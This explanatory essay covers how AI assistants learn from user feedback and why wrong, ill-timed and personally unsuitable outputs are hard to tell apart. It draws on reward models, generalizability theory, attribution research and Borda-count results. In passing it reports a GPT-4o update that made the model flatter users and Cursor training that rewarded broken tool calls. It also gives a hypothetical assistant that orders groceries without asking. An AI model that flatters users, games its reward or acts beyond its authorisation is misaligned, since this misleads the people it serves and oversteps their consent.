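# Telling wrong, ill-timed and personally unsuitable outputs apart when learning from user feedback

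## How assistants learn from users' reactions

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs that learn to write replies from large amounts of text. The companies behind them keep adjusting these models after release, partly using the ratings users give, the corrections they type and the suggestions they ignore. A negative reaction shows that a user was displeased but rarely shows why, and the reason determines what the assistant should do differently and for whom.

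A user may reject an assistant's output because it is wrong (faulty for anyone), ill-timed (unwelcome at that moment) or personally unsuitable (fine for others, but not for this user). Suppose a user gives a thumbs-down to a recipe for beef lasagne. The recipe may set the oven to 80 °C when the dish needs 180 °C, it may have appeared on the user's screen during a work meeting, or the user may be a vegetarian. The log entry is the same in all three cases, but the first calls for correcting the recipe for everybody, the second for offering the same recipe a few hours later, and the third for offering this user a different recipe while other people still get the beef.

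The example resembles real products. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) announced a feature that did research overnight and presented the results unasked the next morning, including ideas for a quick, healthy dinner. Users could rate the results with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT Pulse*, lists those ratings among the signals that shaped which topics came up next. OpenAI has since moved such daily briefings into a scheduling feature.

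### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a deliberate rating of an output, such as a thumbs-down. Implicit feedback is what a company infers from behaviour, as when someone skips a song, rephrases a request or deletes the code an assistant has just written. Google PAIR's *Feedback + Control*, a chapter of a guidebook for designers of AI products, makes much the same distinction and warns that behaviour is an unreliable sign of what people want. Someone who interacts with an item may want more like it, may be trying to dismiss it, or may have been only briefly curious.

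Companies often combine explicit and implicit signals into one measure. *TRACE* (2026) describes a system for finding faults in AI agents that detects thumbs-down ratings, abandoned sessions, rephrased or repeated questions and frustrated language. It multiplies its confidence in each signal by a weight (1.0 for explicit signals, 0.8 or 0.5 for implicit ones) and keeps the highest result. Sessions that score at least 0.7 or contain any explicit signal go on to root-cause analysis. A thumbs-down detected with certainty scores 1.0, and a strong implicit signal (weight 0.8) detected with 90% confidence scores 0.72, so both pass. The score measures only the system's confidence that the user was unhappy, so the reason has to be found from other information.

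How much a company can learn about the reason for a rating depends on what it stores with the rating. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user gives a thumbs up or down, the company keeps the entire conversation for up to five years, together with any custom style or conversation preferences. It separates the feedback from the user's ID before using it and does not combine it with the user's other conversations. This protects privacy but also limits what can be learned about the lasagne. Anyone who rereads the stored conversation can check the oven temperature, but will probably find no trace of the meeting. The vegetarian diet appears only if the user mentioned it in that conversation or in the stored preferences.

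Some products ask users to give a reason for their reaction. ChatGPT's thumbs-down comes with a menu labelled "Select an issue", whose options include "Safety or Legal concern". A menu helps only with users who fill it in, and only if its options separate the complaints that matter.

### From a reaction to a changed model

Assistants usually learn from human judgements through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements as a score. The assistant then learns to produce outputs that score highly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole process for the chat characters that Meta runs on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators read a conversation with two alternative replies and choose the more engaging one.

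To turn such choices into scores, Nie and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers output A to output B as the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If a lasagne recipe with the right temperature scores 2.0 and one with the wrong temperature scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5. σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that people will choose the correct recipe about 82% of the time. Equal scores would give exactly 0.5. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would also give about 0.82.

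At the start of training, the scores are poor guesses. For each recorded choice, the training procedure computes a penalty, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and adjusts the reward model's weights (its internal numbers) to reduce it. If the annotator picks the recipe that already scores 2.0, the penalty is 0.20 and the weights change little. If the annotator picks the other one, the penalty is 1.70 and the procedure pushes the two scores about four and a half times as hard. Over many comparisons, the scores come to reproduce people's choices.

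The scores can reflect only what the reward model receives as input. In Nie and colleagues' work, the input is the reply, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the character description and the conversation so far. If something outside that text influenced the annotator or the user, the formula has no term for it, and the reward model can only attribute its effect to the text.

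Reinforcement learning then changes the assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company gives the language model a prompt, has it write several responses, rates them according to the reward signals, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. There are usually several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response, and their relative weights shape the assistant's behaviour.

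A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single reply, with no rival reply to compare, so it needs different handling. Nie and colleagues trained separate models to predict, from a conversation and a reply, how likely a user was to give a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a "love" emoji, write feedback, or carry on chatting within ten minutes. They took a thumbs-down to indicate a "poor quality, inaccurate, or unhelpful response". That description fits the example of the lasagne at 80 °C better than those of the meeting or the vegetarian. Reactions from live users stayed noisy even after extensive filtering, so the team based the main reward on the annotators' comparisons. They kept only the thumbs-up and carry-on-chatting predictions, which they used to select training examples.

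OpenAI had gone further in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a separate reward signal. After withdrawing the update, which had made the model flatter its users, OpenAI explained that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". Something did go wrong with each of the three lasagnes, but the recipe was at fault in only one.

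*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a company that makes a coding assistant, updates its model from users' reactions in about five hours. In that time, Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, tests the result and releases it. It measures, among other things, whether the assistant's edits stay in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up.

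The team's experience also shows that training can reinforce behaviour no user asked for, depending on how examples are recorded. At first the team discarded every example in which the model made a broken call to a tool, such as one for reading files or running commands. Training then favoured broken calls on tasks where the model was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward. The team fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

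An update to a shared model's weights can affect everyone who uses it, whereas many complaints concern one person. Google PAIR's suggested thank-you messages for a running app reflect this difference. In response to the same press of a feedback button, the app could say that the feedback will "improve future run recommendations", which covers all users, that it will improve "your future run recommendations", or that the next run will not include hills. Each message commits the company to a different scope, meaning the set of users and situations in which the feedback will change anything.

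### What people write back

What users write should be more informative than their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and they write plenty. In *Learning from Naturally Occurring Feedback*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) looked for unsolicited remarks in which users respond to the quality of an answer. One of the three read the first 300 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with language models. Removing non-English and offensive conversations left 223, of which 77 contained feedback, with 101 instances in total.

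They sorted the instances into five categories, four negative and one positive. The table below gives the count for each category and, for the negative ones, invented messages from our three lasagne users.

| Category | Instances | Oven at 80 °C | During a meeting | Vegetarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | 37 | "A lasagne recipe that actually cooks" | "Dinner ideas for this evening" | "A lasagne recipe without meat" |
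| Asking for clarification | 24 | "Is 80 °C right?" | "Is this for today?" | "Does this have beef in it?" |
| Pointing out an error, with a correction | 18 | "No, 180 °C" | "No, send it after six" | "No, I wanted lentils" |
| Pointing out an error, without a correction | 13 | "That's wrong" | "Not this" | "That's no good" |
| Praise | 9 | | | |

Each negative row could include outputs that were wrong, ill-timed or unsuitable for that user, because the categories describe what the user does (asks again, objects, queries), not why the user is dissatisfied. Don-Yehiya and colleagues designed them this way so that a reader could identify them directly from the text, without complex subjective interpretation. Even so, the sorting is hard to automate. When they had a language model search the same conversations, it flagged 134 passages, and only 58 of those matched the human labels.

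Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that when a user rephrases a request, the two answers can serve as a comparison for training, on the assumption that the second is better than the first. For the vegetarian, the beef recipe would become the rejected output and the meatless one the chosen output. That accurately records what this user wanted, but it would be a mistake to generalise the preference to everyone who asks for lasagne.

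People find more of these remarks when they look more thoroughly. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used the same categories but labelled every user message after the first. They call these remarks implicit feedback because users haven't pressed a rating button. They randomly sampled 34 conversations from WildChat, a log of people using GPT models for everyday tasks, and found feedback in 30 of the second messages. Most feedback was negative. The sample is small, but it suggests that a company with chat logs has plenty of complaints to learn from.

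Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) returned to the subject in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* and examined how many of those complaints hold for everyone. One user had asked for a pasta recipe and then said that it should be vegan. Under the categories, this counts as an error pointed out with a correction, just like a note that the oven temperature is off. The researchers therefore used a language model to classify whether each complaint would improve the answer for any other user with the same question. The result was yes for 47.9% of them. A human annotator checked 165 of the classifications and found 86.1% correct, so the share is approximate, but about half of the complaints appear to have been matters of taste or circumstance. A "no" covers both a dislike of the tone and anything specific to the user's own context, so the test would not distinguish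 the meeting example from the vegetarian one.

Asking people directly for their reasons separates wrong, ill-timed and personally unsuitable outputs better, but still not fully. *Putting HUMANS first* evaluates AI models that work with speech.

*Putting HUMANS first* (2026) sorts 621 cases of dissatisfaction into 25 categories of failure. Of these cases, 352 (56.7%) mention conversational quality, such as a monotone or overly formal delivery or an answer that runs too long. These categories record reasons for dissatisfaction, whereas the chat categories record only actions. But "too long" can still mean too long for anybody, for someone in a hurry, or for a person who always likes short answers.

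### One button, several reasons

Recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos in a social media feed, have the same difficulty with a simpler signal, the "Not interested" button. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 people who used Chinese platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Twenty-one reported marking posts as "Not interested", for different reasons. Some had no interest in the content, and some objected to advertisements or poor quality. One liked fashion posts in general but found that many did not match her taste. Several wanted a less repetitive feed.

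A badly made post is like the lasagne with the wrong temperature, which was a wrong output, and a fashion post that doesn't suit the user's taste is like the beef offered to a vegetarian, which was personally unsuitable. A repetitive post is closer to the ill-timed meeting, because the user might have welcomed it after seeing fewer like it. The study had only 34 participants, 25 of them aged 18 to 25, so it cannot establish how common each reason is, but it does show that participants used the same button for all of them.

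It is also unclear what users mean when they don't press "Not interested". Twenty participants told Li and colleagues that they ignored posts or swiped past them on purpose, expecting the platform to treat this as a sign that they weren't interested. Li and colleagues call this intentional implicit feedback, and the platform may be unable to distinguish it from the swipe of someone who is merely moving on. One participant pressed "Not interested" only for content she deeply detested. Another swiped past posts instead of pressing the button because she believed that if many users marked a post that way, it might no longer reach people who needed it.

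## Three kinds of fault and how they differ

The three kinds of fault differ in what would have to change to remove the complaint. An output is wrong if only a different output would do. Instructions to bake lasagne at 80 °C, for example, would fail for anyone at any time. An output is ill-timed if the same person would have been pleased with it at another moment. It is personally unsuitable if it suits other people who make the same request but would not suit this person at another time either.

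The kind of fault also determines where the lesson from the feedback applies. If the output was wrong, the lesson applies to everyone who makes the same request. If it was ill-timed, the lesson applies at similar moments. If it was personally unsuitable, the lesson applies only to the user who gave the feedback.

These definitions compare what happened with what would have happened, so they don't depend on how the user words the complaint. They also don't assign blame. A meat recipe is personally unsuitable for a vegetarian even if she has never mentioned her diet and the assistant couldn't have known about it.

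### Satisfaction as a sum

For a fixed request, a simple formula expresses the satisfaction of user u with output y at moment t:

s(u, t, y) = q(y) + a(u, y) + b(t, y) + c(u, t, y) + noise

The first term, q(y), is how satisfying the output is for users in general. The term a(u, y) is how much this user's lasting needs and tastes raise or lower that figure, and b(t, y) is how much the moment raises or lowers it for anybody. The term c(u, t, y) is the further adjustment for this user at this kind of moment. For example, beef lasagne on a Friday doesn't suit a Catholic who avoids meat on Fridays, even though that person is happy with it on a Thursday and most other people are happy with it on a Friday. Noise is everything else, such as a slip of the thumb.

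Suppose satisfaction runs from 0 to 10, a score below 4 earns a thumbs-down, and the noise happens to be zero.

| Case | q(y) | a(u, y) | b(t, y) | c(u, t, y) | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oven at 80 °C | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| During a meeting | 8 | 0 | −5 | 0 | 3 |
| Vegetarian | 8 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Avoids meat on Fridays, on a Friday | 8 | 0 | 0 | −5 | 3 |

The totals are identical, and the total is all that a thumbs-down reflects.

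The table uses a typical meat-eater at a typical moment as its baseline. Statisticians usually use the average over all users and moments instead, which makes the split between q and a depend on who the users are. If half of them are vegetarian, average satisfaction with the correct beef recipe is 5.5, with the meat-eaters 2.5 above it and the vegetarians 2.5 below. On a site that only vegetarians use, the average is 3, the same as for the oven at 80 °C. A low q(y) therefore shows that a particular group of users shares a dislike, but not that the recipe has a fault.

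The formula is also simplified. Robert Brennan's teaching module *Generalizability Theory* gives a fuller version for an essay test: an overall average plus seven effects, one each for the person, the essay question and the rater, one for each pair of these, and one for all three together, which also includes any remaining error. If outputs, users and moments replace people, questions and raters, three of the seven effects don't involve the output: some users rate everything low, all ratings are lower at some moments, and some users are hard to please at certain times of day. The shorter formula folds these into a, b and c. They cancel out when one user compares two outputs at one sitting, because they lower both scores equally, but they remain in a single thumbs-down.

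### Estimating the terms

Psychologists who design tests face much the same problem. A student's essay mark depends on the student, but also on the question, the examiner and the day. Shavelson and Webb (1981) explain in *Generalizability Theory*, a review of the field, that classical test theory treated all these other influences as a single undifferentiated error. Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser (1963), in *Theory of Generalizability*, instead asked how well one can generalise from a single observation to the whole universe of observations it came from. The same question arises when deciding how widely to apply the lesson from a complaint. A thumbs-down may be a sample of what all users would feel, of what this user always feels, or of what people feel in meetings.

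Generalizability theory uses variance components, which measure how much of the spread in scores comes from each source. Crossed data, in which the same people judge the same things, work best for estimating them. In this example, three users each rate the same three recipes once.

| Recipe | First meat-eater | Second meat-eater | Vegetarian | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beef, 180 °C | 9 | 9 | 3 | 7 |
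| Beef, 80 °C | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lentil, 180 °C | 7 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Average | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The calculation starts with a "mean square" for each source. The recipes' averages differ from the overall average of 5 by 2, −4 and 2, and the squares of these differences add up to 24. Multiplying by 3, the number of ratings behind each average, and dividing by 2, one less than the number of recipes, gives 36. The same steps give 3 for the users. For the remainder, predicting each rating from its row and column averages leaves squared errors that add up to 28, and dividing by 4 gives 7.

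Part of the 36 is due to the remainder, so the component for recipes is (36 − 7) / 3, or about 9.7. For users the same formula gives (3 − 7) / 3, or about −1.3, which is impossible for a variance. Small tables often produce negative estimates, and Shavelson and Webb report that Cronbach and his co-authors later suggested replacing them with zero. On this evidence, recipes are the biggest source of variation, at 9.7 against 7 for the remainder.

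The vegetarian's aversion to beef is part of that 7. She rated the correct beef recipe 3 points lower than the averages predict and the lentil recipe 3 points higher. These differences look like a(u, y), but they could be noise because she rated each recipe only once. A Council of Europe text on analysing tests makes the same point about John, who does especially well on the first two items, and Mary, who does badly on the third. With one observation for each person-item pair, an analyst can estimate only the sum of the interaction and the error.

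The table has another gap because all nine ratings come from one moment. If the users were in a meeting, every recipe's average includes b(t, y), and nobody could tell from the data. Likewise, c(u, t, y) can't be distinguished from a(u, y). Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls this "the problem of one". It arises whenever a study includes only one essay question, one rater or one occasion, and a bigger sample of the same kind doesn't fix it. A smaller additional study can help if the same people experience at least two of the conditions.

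Shavelson and Webb use a study of disaster survivors to show how much information can be lost. Two interviewers each spoke to 20 survivors, and two raters scored the survivors' anxiety from the interviews. Real differences between survivors had a variance of 1.84. The interaction between survivor and interviewer had a variance of 1.82, because the two interviewers drew different information from the same people. The generalizability coefficient, which runs from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect), was 0.33 for a score from one interviewer and one rater.

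If the researchers had used only one interviewer, the survivor-interviewer variance would have counted as real differences between survivors. By Brennan's formula, the coefficient would have been (1.84 + 1.82) / 5.51, or 0.66, and the scores would have looked twice as dependable as they were. A company that gets feedback from each user in only one kind of situation risks the same error, mistaking a reaction to the situation for a lasting preference.

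The faults are even harder to tell apart in chat logs, because an assistant usually writes a reply for one user, who sees it once and reacts once. The logs therefore contain only single cells from different tables. Each reaction combines every term of the formula, and collecting a million such reactions doesn't separate the terms.

Even with good crossed data, variance components only describe the spread across all the ratings. They can show that taste matters more than timing for recipes in general, but not which of the two caused a particular complaint. They are also hard to estimate precisely. Shavelson and Webb call this the theory's "Achilles heel" and note that estimates generally become less stable as a study includes more sources of variation. Separating the three kinds of fault requires at least three sources, namely outputs, users and moments.

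### Kelley's three questions

In 1967 the social psychologist Harold Kelley proposed that people explain each other's reactions by noticing what a reaction varies with, which they can do without computing variances. In his covariation model, they consider whether other people react to the object in the same way (consensus), whether this person reacts differently to other objects (distinctiveness), and whether this person reacts to the object in the same way every time (consistency).

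If other people react the same way, and the person reacts this way only to this object and does so every time, the theory attributes the reaction to the object. If the person reacts alone, reacts the same way to everything and does so every time, it attributes the reaction to the person. If the reaction comes and goes, it attributes it to the circumstances. Kelley (1973), in *The processes of causal attribution*, summarised the theory and added that people with only one observation fall back on assumptions about what usually causes such a reaction. Someone interpreting a single thumbs-down has only one observation too.

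In *The How and What of Why*, McArthur (1972) tested the model on Yale undergraduates. She gave 64 of them short reports such as "John laughs at the comedian", each with three statements that set consensus, distinctiveness and consistency high or low. Another 23 students read the reports without the statements. When all three factors were high, 61% of answers named the comedian (or the equivalent), compared with 18% without the statements. When only consistency was high, 86% named John, compared with 24%. Students were more likely to name the circumstances when consistency was low, whether the other two factors were high or low.

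This broadly matches the three kinds of fault. Most users complain about the lasagne at 80 °C every time. The vegetarian complains about beef every time, but the meat-eaters don't complain about it at all. The person who objects to a recipe during a meeting doesn't object to the same recipe in the evening.

The fit is looser in detail. Kelley's pattern for the person includes low distinctiveness, which describes someone who complains about everything. The vegetarian complains about beef but is delighted with lentils, so distinctiveness is high. McArthur interprets this combination (low consensus, high distinctiveness, high consistency) as an interaction between a person and a particular object. Her example is Ralph, who trips over Joan's feet when they dance, though nobody else does and he doesn't trip over anyone else's. This interaction is a(u, y) in the formula. The students found this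 pattern harder to interpret, and 35% of their answers named person and object together, compared with 23% without the information.

Kelley's "circumstances" also combine two terms. A recipe is ill-timed during a meeting for any user, so b(t, y) supports a rule about meetings for everyone. Beef is a bad suggestion on Fridays only for some users, so c(u, t, y) supports a rule about one person's Fridays. After using consistency to trace a fault to the moment, a system therefore has to check consensus again to tell which rule applies.

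The model fits wrong outputs least well, because whether users agree that an output is bad doesn't determine whether it is wrong. If a recipe for home-canned beans gives too short a processing time, most readers will notice nothing, and only one food scientist may object. The model describes how people infer causes, and in this case they would mistakenly attribute the objection to the scientist's unusual tastes.

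People may also struggle to make this distinction by hand. In McArthur's experiment, consensus accounted for only about 6% of the variance in answers that named the person, compared with 22% for distinctiveness and 16% for consistency. Yet consensus is the main clue that separates a wrong recipe from an unsuitable one. Students given no extra information also tended to name the person rather than the object as the cause, even for everyday events. For four of these events, including Ralph's dancing, they named the person 35 times and the object three times. The students were male undergraduates reading invented one-line stories, so the figures may not apply to staff who review chat logs. If reviewers share this tendency, they will attribute some real errors to the user's taste.

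*Relating Covariation Information to Causal Dimensions through Principles of Contrast and Invariance*, by Van Overwalle and Heylighen, connects Kelley's clues more closely to scope. In their studies, consensus mainly affected whether people judged a cause to be inside or outside the person, consistency whether they judged it lasting or passing, and distinctiveness whether they judged it general or specific. For example, John's trouble is specific to maths if he fails only his maths exam, and broader if he fails all his exams.

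Their third dimension covers how far a lesson extends to other requests, which the formula leaves out because it holds the request fixed. The vegetarian's complaint about lasagne should also affect her results for stew. The correction to the oven temperature may apply to only one recipe, or the assistant may have the same trouble with every baked dish.

### Cases that strain the definitions

The vegan pasta request that Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe is harder to classify than the vegetarian's lasagne. The user mentioned "vegan" late, which could reflect a personal trait that the assistant didn't know about or a part of the request that the user forgot to type. The definitions compare people who make "the same request", so the classification depends on whether "vegan" counts as part of the request.

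A workable rule is to treat what the user has said so far in the conversation and any operator instructions as part of the request, and everything else about the user as a fact about the person. Under this rule, the first recipe, which contains parmesan, is personally unsuitable, because most people who type those words would accept it. Once the user has said "vegan", a second recipe with parmesan is wrong, because it fails anyone who has made that request. On a vegan cooking site whose operator has told the assistant to avoid animal products, the first recipe is wrong too.

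The rule still doesn't show why the user made the remark. She could say the same thing because she is vegan or because she is cooking for a vegan friend this evening. In the second case, the system should apply the feedback only to this evening, because storing "vegan" in her profile would give her unsuitable recipes for months.

A personal complaint can still reveal a general weakness in how the assistant handles an open request, and the vegan complaint may be an example. Don-Yehiya and colleagues warned in their classifier's instructions that applying personal feedback might worsen the answer for a general user. Making all pasta vegan would do that, but asking about diets first, or adding a line on how to replace the cheese, might not.

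An outdated answer should be corrected for everyone, not saved for a better time, even though it meets the definition of ill-timed. Suppose an assistant tells a user that a supermarket opens at ten on Sundays, but the supermarket stopped opening on Sundays within the past year. The answer meets the definition because the user would have welcomed it a year ago.

The date is part of the question. "Is it open on Sundays?" means "Is it open on Sundays now?", so the same words a year later make a different request. An out-of-date answer is therefore wrong for anyone who asks at that later date. A meeting, by contrast, affects whether someone wants to receive a recipe but not whether the recipe works.

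If an assistant gave the right opening hours last year and the hours have since changed, the old answer was still correct when it was given, and a system learning from the old log should not treat it as an error. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took a similar precaution when they had models rewrite criticised answers, instructing them to use only information available when the user asked the question.

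The difference between ill-timed and personally unsuitable outputs is partly one of duration, and an explanation too advanced for a beginner falls between the two. It suits other people who ask the same question and won't suit this user tomorrow, so it looks personally unsuitable. In a year, though, the user may find it just right and the simple version tedious. "Personally unsuitable" is still the better label, because the user's knowledge has to change and that is a fact about the person, but what the system learns from the feedback should expire. Even a lasting preference, such as a vegetarian's, may change. The formula assumes that a(u, y) stays constant, which is reasonable over a week but wrong over a course of study.

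Finally, suppose an assistant suggests lasagne at six in the evening, just as the user is wondering what to cook, and orders the ingredients without asking. The ti​ming and the recipe are good, but the user objects to the purchase. Doing too much is a feature of the output that could be any of the three kinds of fault. If nobody who asked for dinner ideas would accept an unauthorised purchase, the output is wrong. If many users like automatic orders but this one never does, it is personally unsuitable. If she likes them only in busy weeks, it is ill-timed. Judging the suggestion and the purchase separately helps, because a single thumbs-down for both could teach the system to stop suggesting dinner.

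### Correct but unwelcome outputs

A user has left a lasagne on the counter overnight and asks whether it is safe to eat. The assistant replies that it is not and should go in the bin. The user, who was looking forward to lunch, presses thumbs-down.

The answer is a correct but unwelcome output, meaning one without fault that the user rejects because they dislike what it says. It fits none of the three definitions. It isn't wrong, it would be no more welcome at another moment, and most people in the same position would dislike it too. The complaint would disappear only if the state of the lasagne changed. The complaint therefore offers no lesson about content for any user or situation, although the user may have a fair point about a blunt or preachy tone.

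A formula for satisfaction cannot distinguish correct but unwelcome outputs from wrong ones. If nearly everyone dislikes the answer about the lasagne, q(y) is low, just as it is for the oven at 80 °C. If the assistant had said that the lasagne was fine, q(y) might have been high at first. Ratings from more users would only make the estimate of q(y) more precise. To tell an unwelcome answer from a wrong one, someone has to check it against something other than users' reactions, such as food safety advice.

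### Whether the kinds overlap

Real complaints don't fit neatly into three kinds, because a single output can have several faults at once. For example, the recipe could set the oven to 80 °C, contain beef and reach a vegetarian in the middle of a meeting. The formula can represent this combination because its terms add up, but a single label can't. Labelling the output only "ill-timed" because the user mentioned the meeting would leave the temperature uncorrected. Each fault therefore needs its own label.

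A second objection is that the borders between the three kinds of fault are vague, and the example of the beginner partly supports it. The number of people affected is also a matter of degree. Recipes in cups suit most American cooks and annoy many European ones, so the lesson from a complaint about cups should apply to a group of users, rather than to everyone or only to the person who complained.

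Sorting complaints by scope handles unclear boundaries better than sorting them by name. Scope means which users a change should apply to and when, and both can have intermediate answers, such as "cooks who use metric measures, at any time", "this user, until she has finished the course" or "this user, on Fridays". The three kinds of fault are the common cases, and the names of the others matter little as long as the change reaches the right people at the right times. A correct but unwelcome output needs a content check first, because asking who dislikes it and when would give it a scope it shouldn't have.

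Some evidence suggests that people can apply such a division. The annotator who checked the classifications for Don-Yehiya and colleagues rejected only 7.3% of them and lacked the knowledge to judge another 6.7%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the annotator saw the model's verdict and reasoning before deciding, which makes agreement easier. The test also covered only other users, not other moments.

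A good enough model would not need to sort faults into kinds if it had all the relevant context. Given the user's diet, diary and level of knowledge along with the request, it could learn directly which outputs please which users and when. Likewise, anyone who knows u and t in the formula can estimate a, b and c from enough ratings. But some of what matters is usually hidden context, which affects the user's judgement without reaching the model. The model can then give each complaint the right scope only if someone supplies the missing reason.

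## What a system learns when all complaints count the same

Companies usually train reward models on feedback without knowing the reasons behind it. The argument against pooling all this feedback into one signal has five steps:

1. How much an output pleases people depends on who they are and when they receive it, as well as on the output itself.
2. The reward model receives the request and the output, but not the person or the moment.
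3. It gives each output a single score.
4. The score therefore reflects whatever mix of people and moments produced the feedback.
5. Training on that score changes the assistant for everyone, at every moment.

A company can weaken the argument by giving the reward model more information about the user or the situation, as later sections describe, or by having it predict a range of scores. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) instead questions whether annotators always have a preference to report. Some may pick a reply without favouring either. Such choices add noise, but they don't reduce the differences between people who do have preferences.

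### An alert that is usually a nuisance

Suppose an assistant can alert a user when it is time to leave for her next appointment. In 80% of cases she is already putting on her coat, and the alert is a slight nuisance, worth −1 to her. In the other 20% she has lost track of time, and the alert is worth +10. Silence is always worth 0.

The company asks her each time whether she would rather have had the alert or silence, and she chooses silence 80% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry formula, that share corresponds to a score difference (alert minus silence) of ln(0.2 / 0.8), or about −1.39. The reward model fits the data perfectly and ranks silence higher.

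If the company had asked for numerical ratings and averaged them, the alert would have had the higher average, at 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2. But neither method finds the best policy, which is to alert her only when she has lost track of time.

| Policy | How the company might arrive at it | Average value per moment |
|---|---|---|
| Never alert | Pooled comparisons | 0 |
| Always alert | Averaged ratings | 1.2 |
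| Alert only when she has lost track of time | Knowing the moment | 2.0 |

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for what ideal training does with such scores. It multiplies the probability of each output by e^(k × score), where k measures how strongly the training follows the scores, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose the assistant sent the alert half the time before training. After training, it sends the alert 20% of the time with k = 1 and about 1.5% of the time with k = 3. The 20% happens to equal the share of moments in which she needs an alert, but the alerts arrive at random, so four out of five still reach her while she is putting on her coat.

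The same numbers could result from differences between users rather than between moments. If the alert always annoyed 80% of users and always helped the other 20%, silence would again win 80% of the comparisons. The alert would then be personally unsuitable for most users, whereas in the original example it is ill-timed. The pooled data are identical in both cases, although the company should learn whom to alert in this case and when to alert in the original one.

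Pooling works much better for wrong outputs, such as the lasagne recipe at 80 °C, because the mix of people and moments hardly matters. Lin and Brown prove a version of this for safety in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026). If all users object to unsafe behaviour strongly enough, a reward model trained on unlimited pooled comparisons scores every safe course of action above every unsafe one, however much the users' goals differ. They also trained reward models on simulated movement tasks in which most users shared one goal and supplied ten times as much data as the rest. These models ranked safe behaviour higher but also overrated whatever suited the majority's goal.

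When a reward model has to generalise, it can rank two outputs the wrong way round even though every annotator agrees on the order. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof of this by Ge and others for models that compute their scores from a limited set of features. The error can occur when ranking that pair wrongly lets the model fit the many other comparisons better.

### Why pooled scores follow a voting rule

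Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns in this situation. They write the value of an output as u(a, z), where a is what the model receives (the request and the output) and z is the hidden context. The hidden context can include who the annotator is, the day of the week, the instructions the annotator followed and human inconsistency. In the previous section's formula for satisfaction, both the user and the moment would be part of z.

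Let p(a, b) be the share of comparisons in which a beats b, across all the hidden contexts in the data. The Borda count of an output is its average share of wins against the possible outputs:

BC(a) = average of p(a, b) over all outputs b

An output compared with itself counts as half a win. The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a similar voting rule in the 18th century. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks outputs by their Borda counts, so a scores higher than b exactly when BC(a) > BC(b).

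Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that outputs with higher Borda counts have higher scores when training stops. Training adjusts each output's score until its average predicted win rate equals its actual average win rate, which is its Borda count. An output with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against any given rival, so it must also have a higher Borda count.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, drawn evenly from all pairs, and a model that can give any output any score. Real reward models meet neither condition, so the theorem describes only the direction in which pooling pushes them. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

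When there are only two outputs, the one that wins most comparisons ranks higher, even if the people who preferred the other care far more. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical assistant that helps high school students apply to college. The company asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so training makes the assistant mention the grant less. This slightly improves the service for most students but seriously harms those who need the grant to afford college.

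Expected utility, the average value of an output over all hidden contexts, would favour mentioning the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting numerical ratings by least squares recovers this average, whereas fitting comparisons may not. That can happen even when the majority and the average agree, as in their example with three outputs:

| Output | Value in 60% of contexts | Value in the next 30% | Value in the last 10% | Average value | Borda count |
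|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 |

Output A has the highest average and beats each of the other two, B and C, in 60% of comparisons. B still ranks first because it beats C 90% of the time. Without C in the data, A would rank first.

The ranking of two outputs can therefore depend on which other outputs people saw. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which raising a third response from 2% to 4% of the sampled alternatives reverses the order of the other two. The paper shows that direct preference optimisation, which trains an assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model, also follows Borda count.

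Shirali and colleagues call another consequence "mediocrity promotion". In their example, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer a medium length. Long and short summaries tie for the highest average value, but the medium length narrowly wins on Borda count. A company might conclude that its users generally like medium summaries when most of them want something else.

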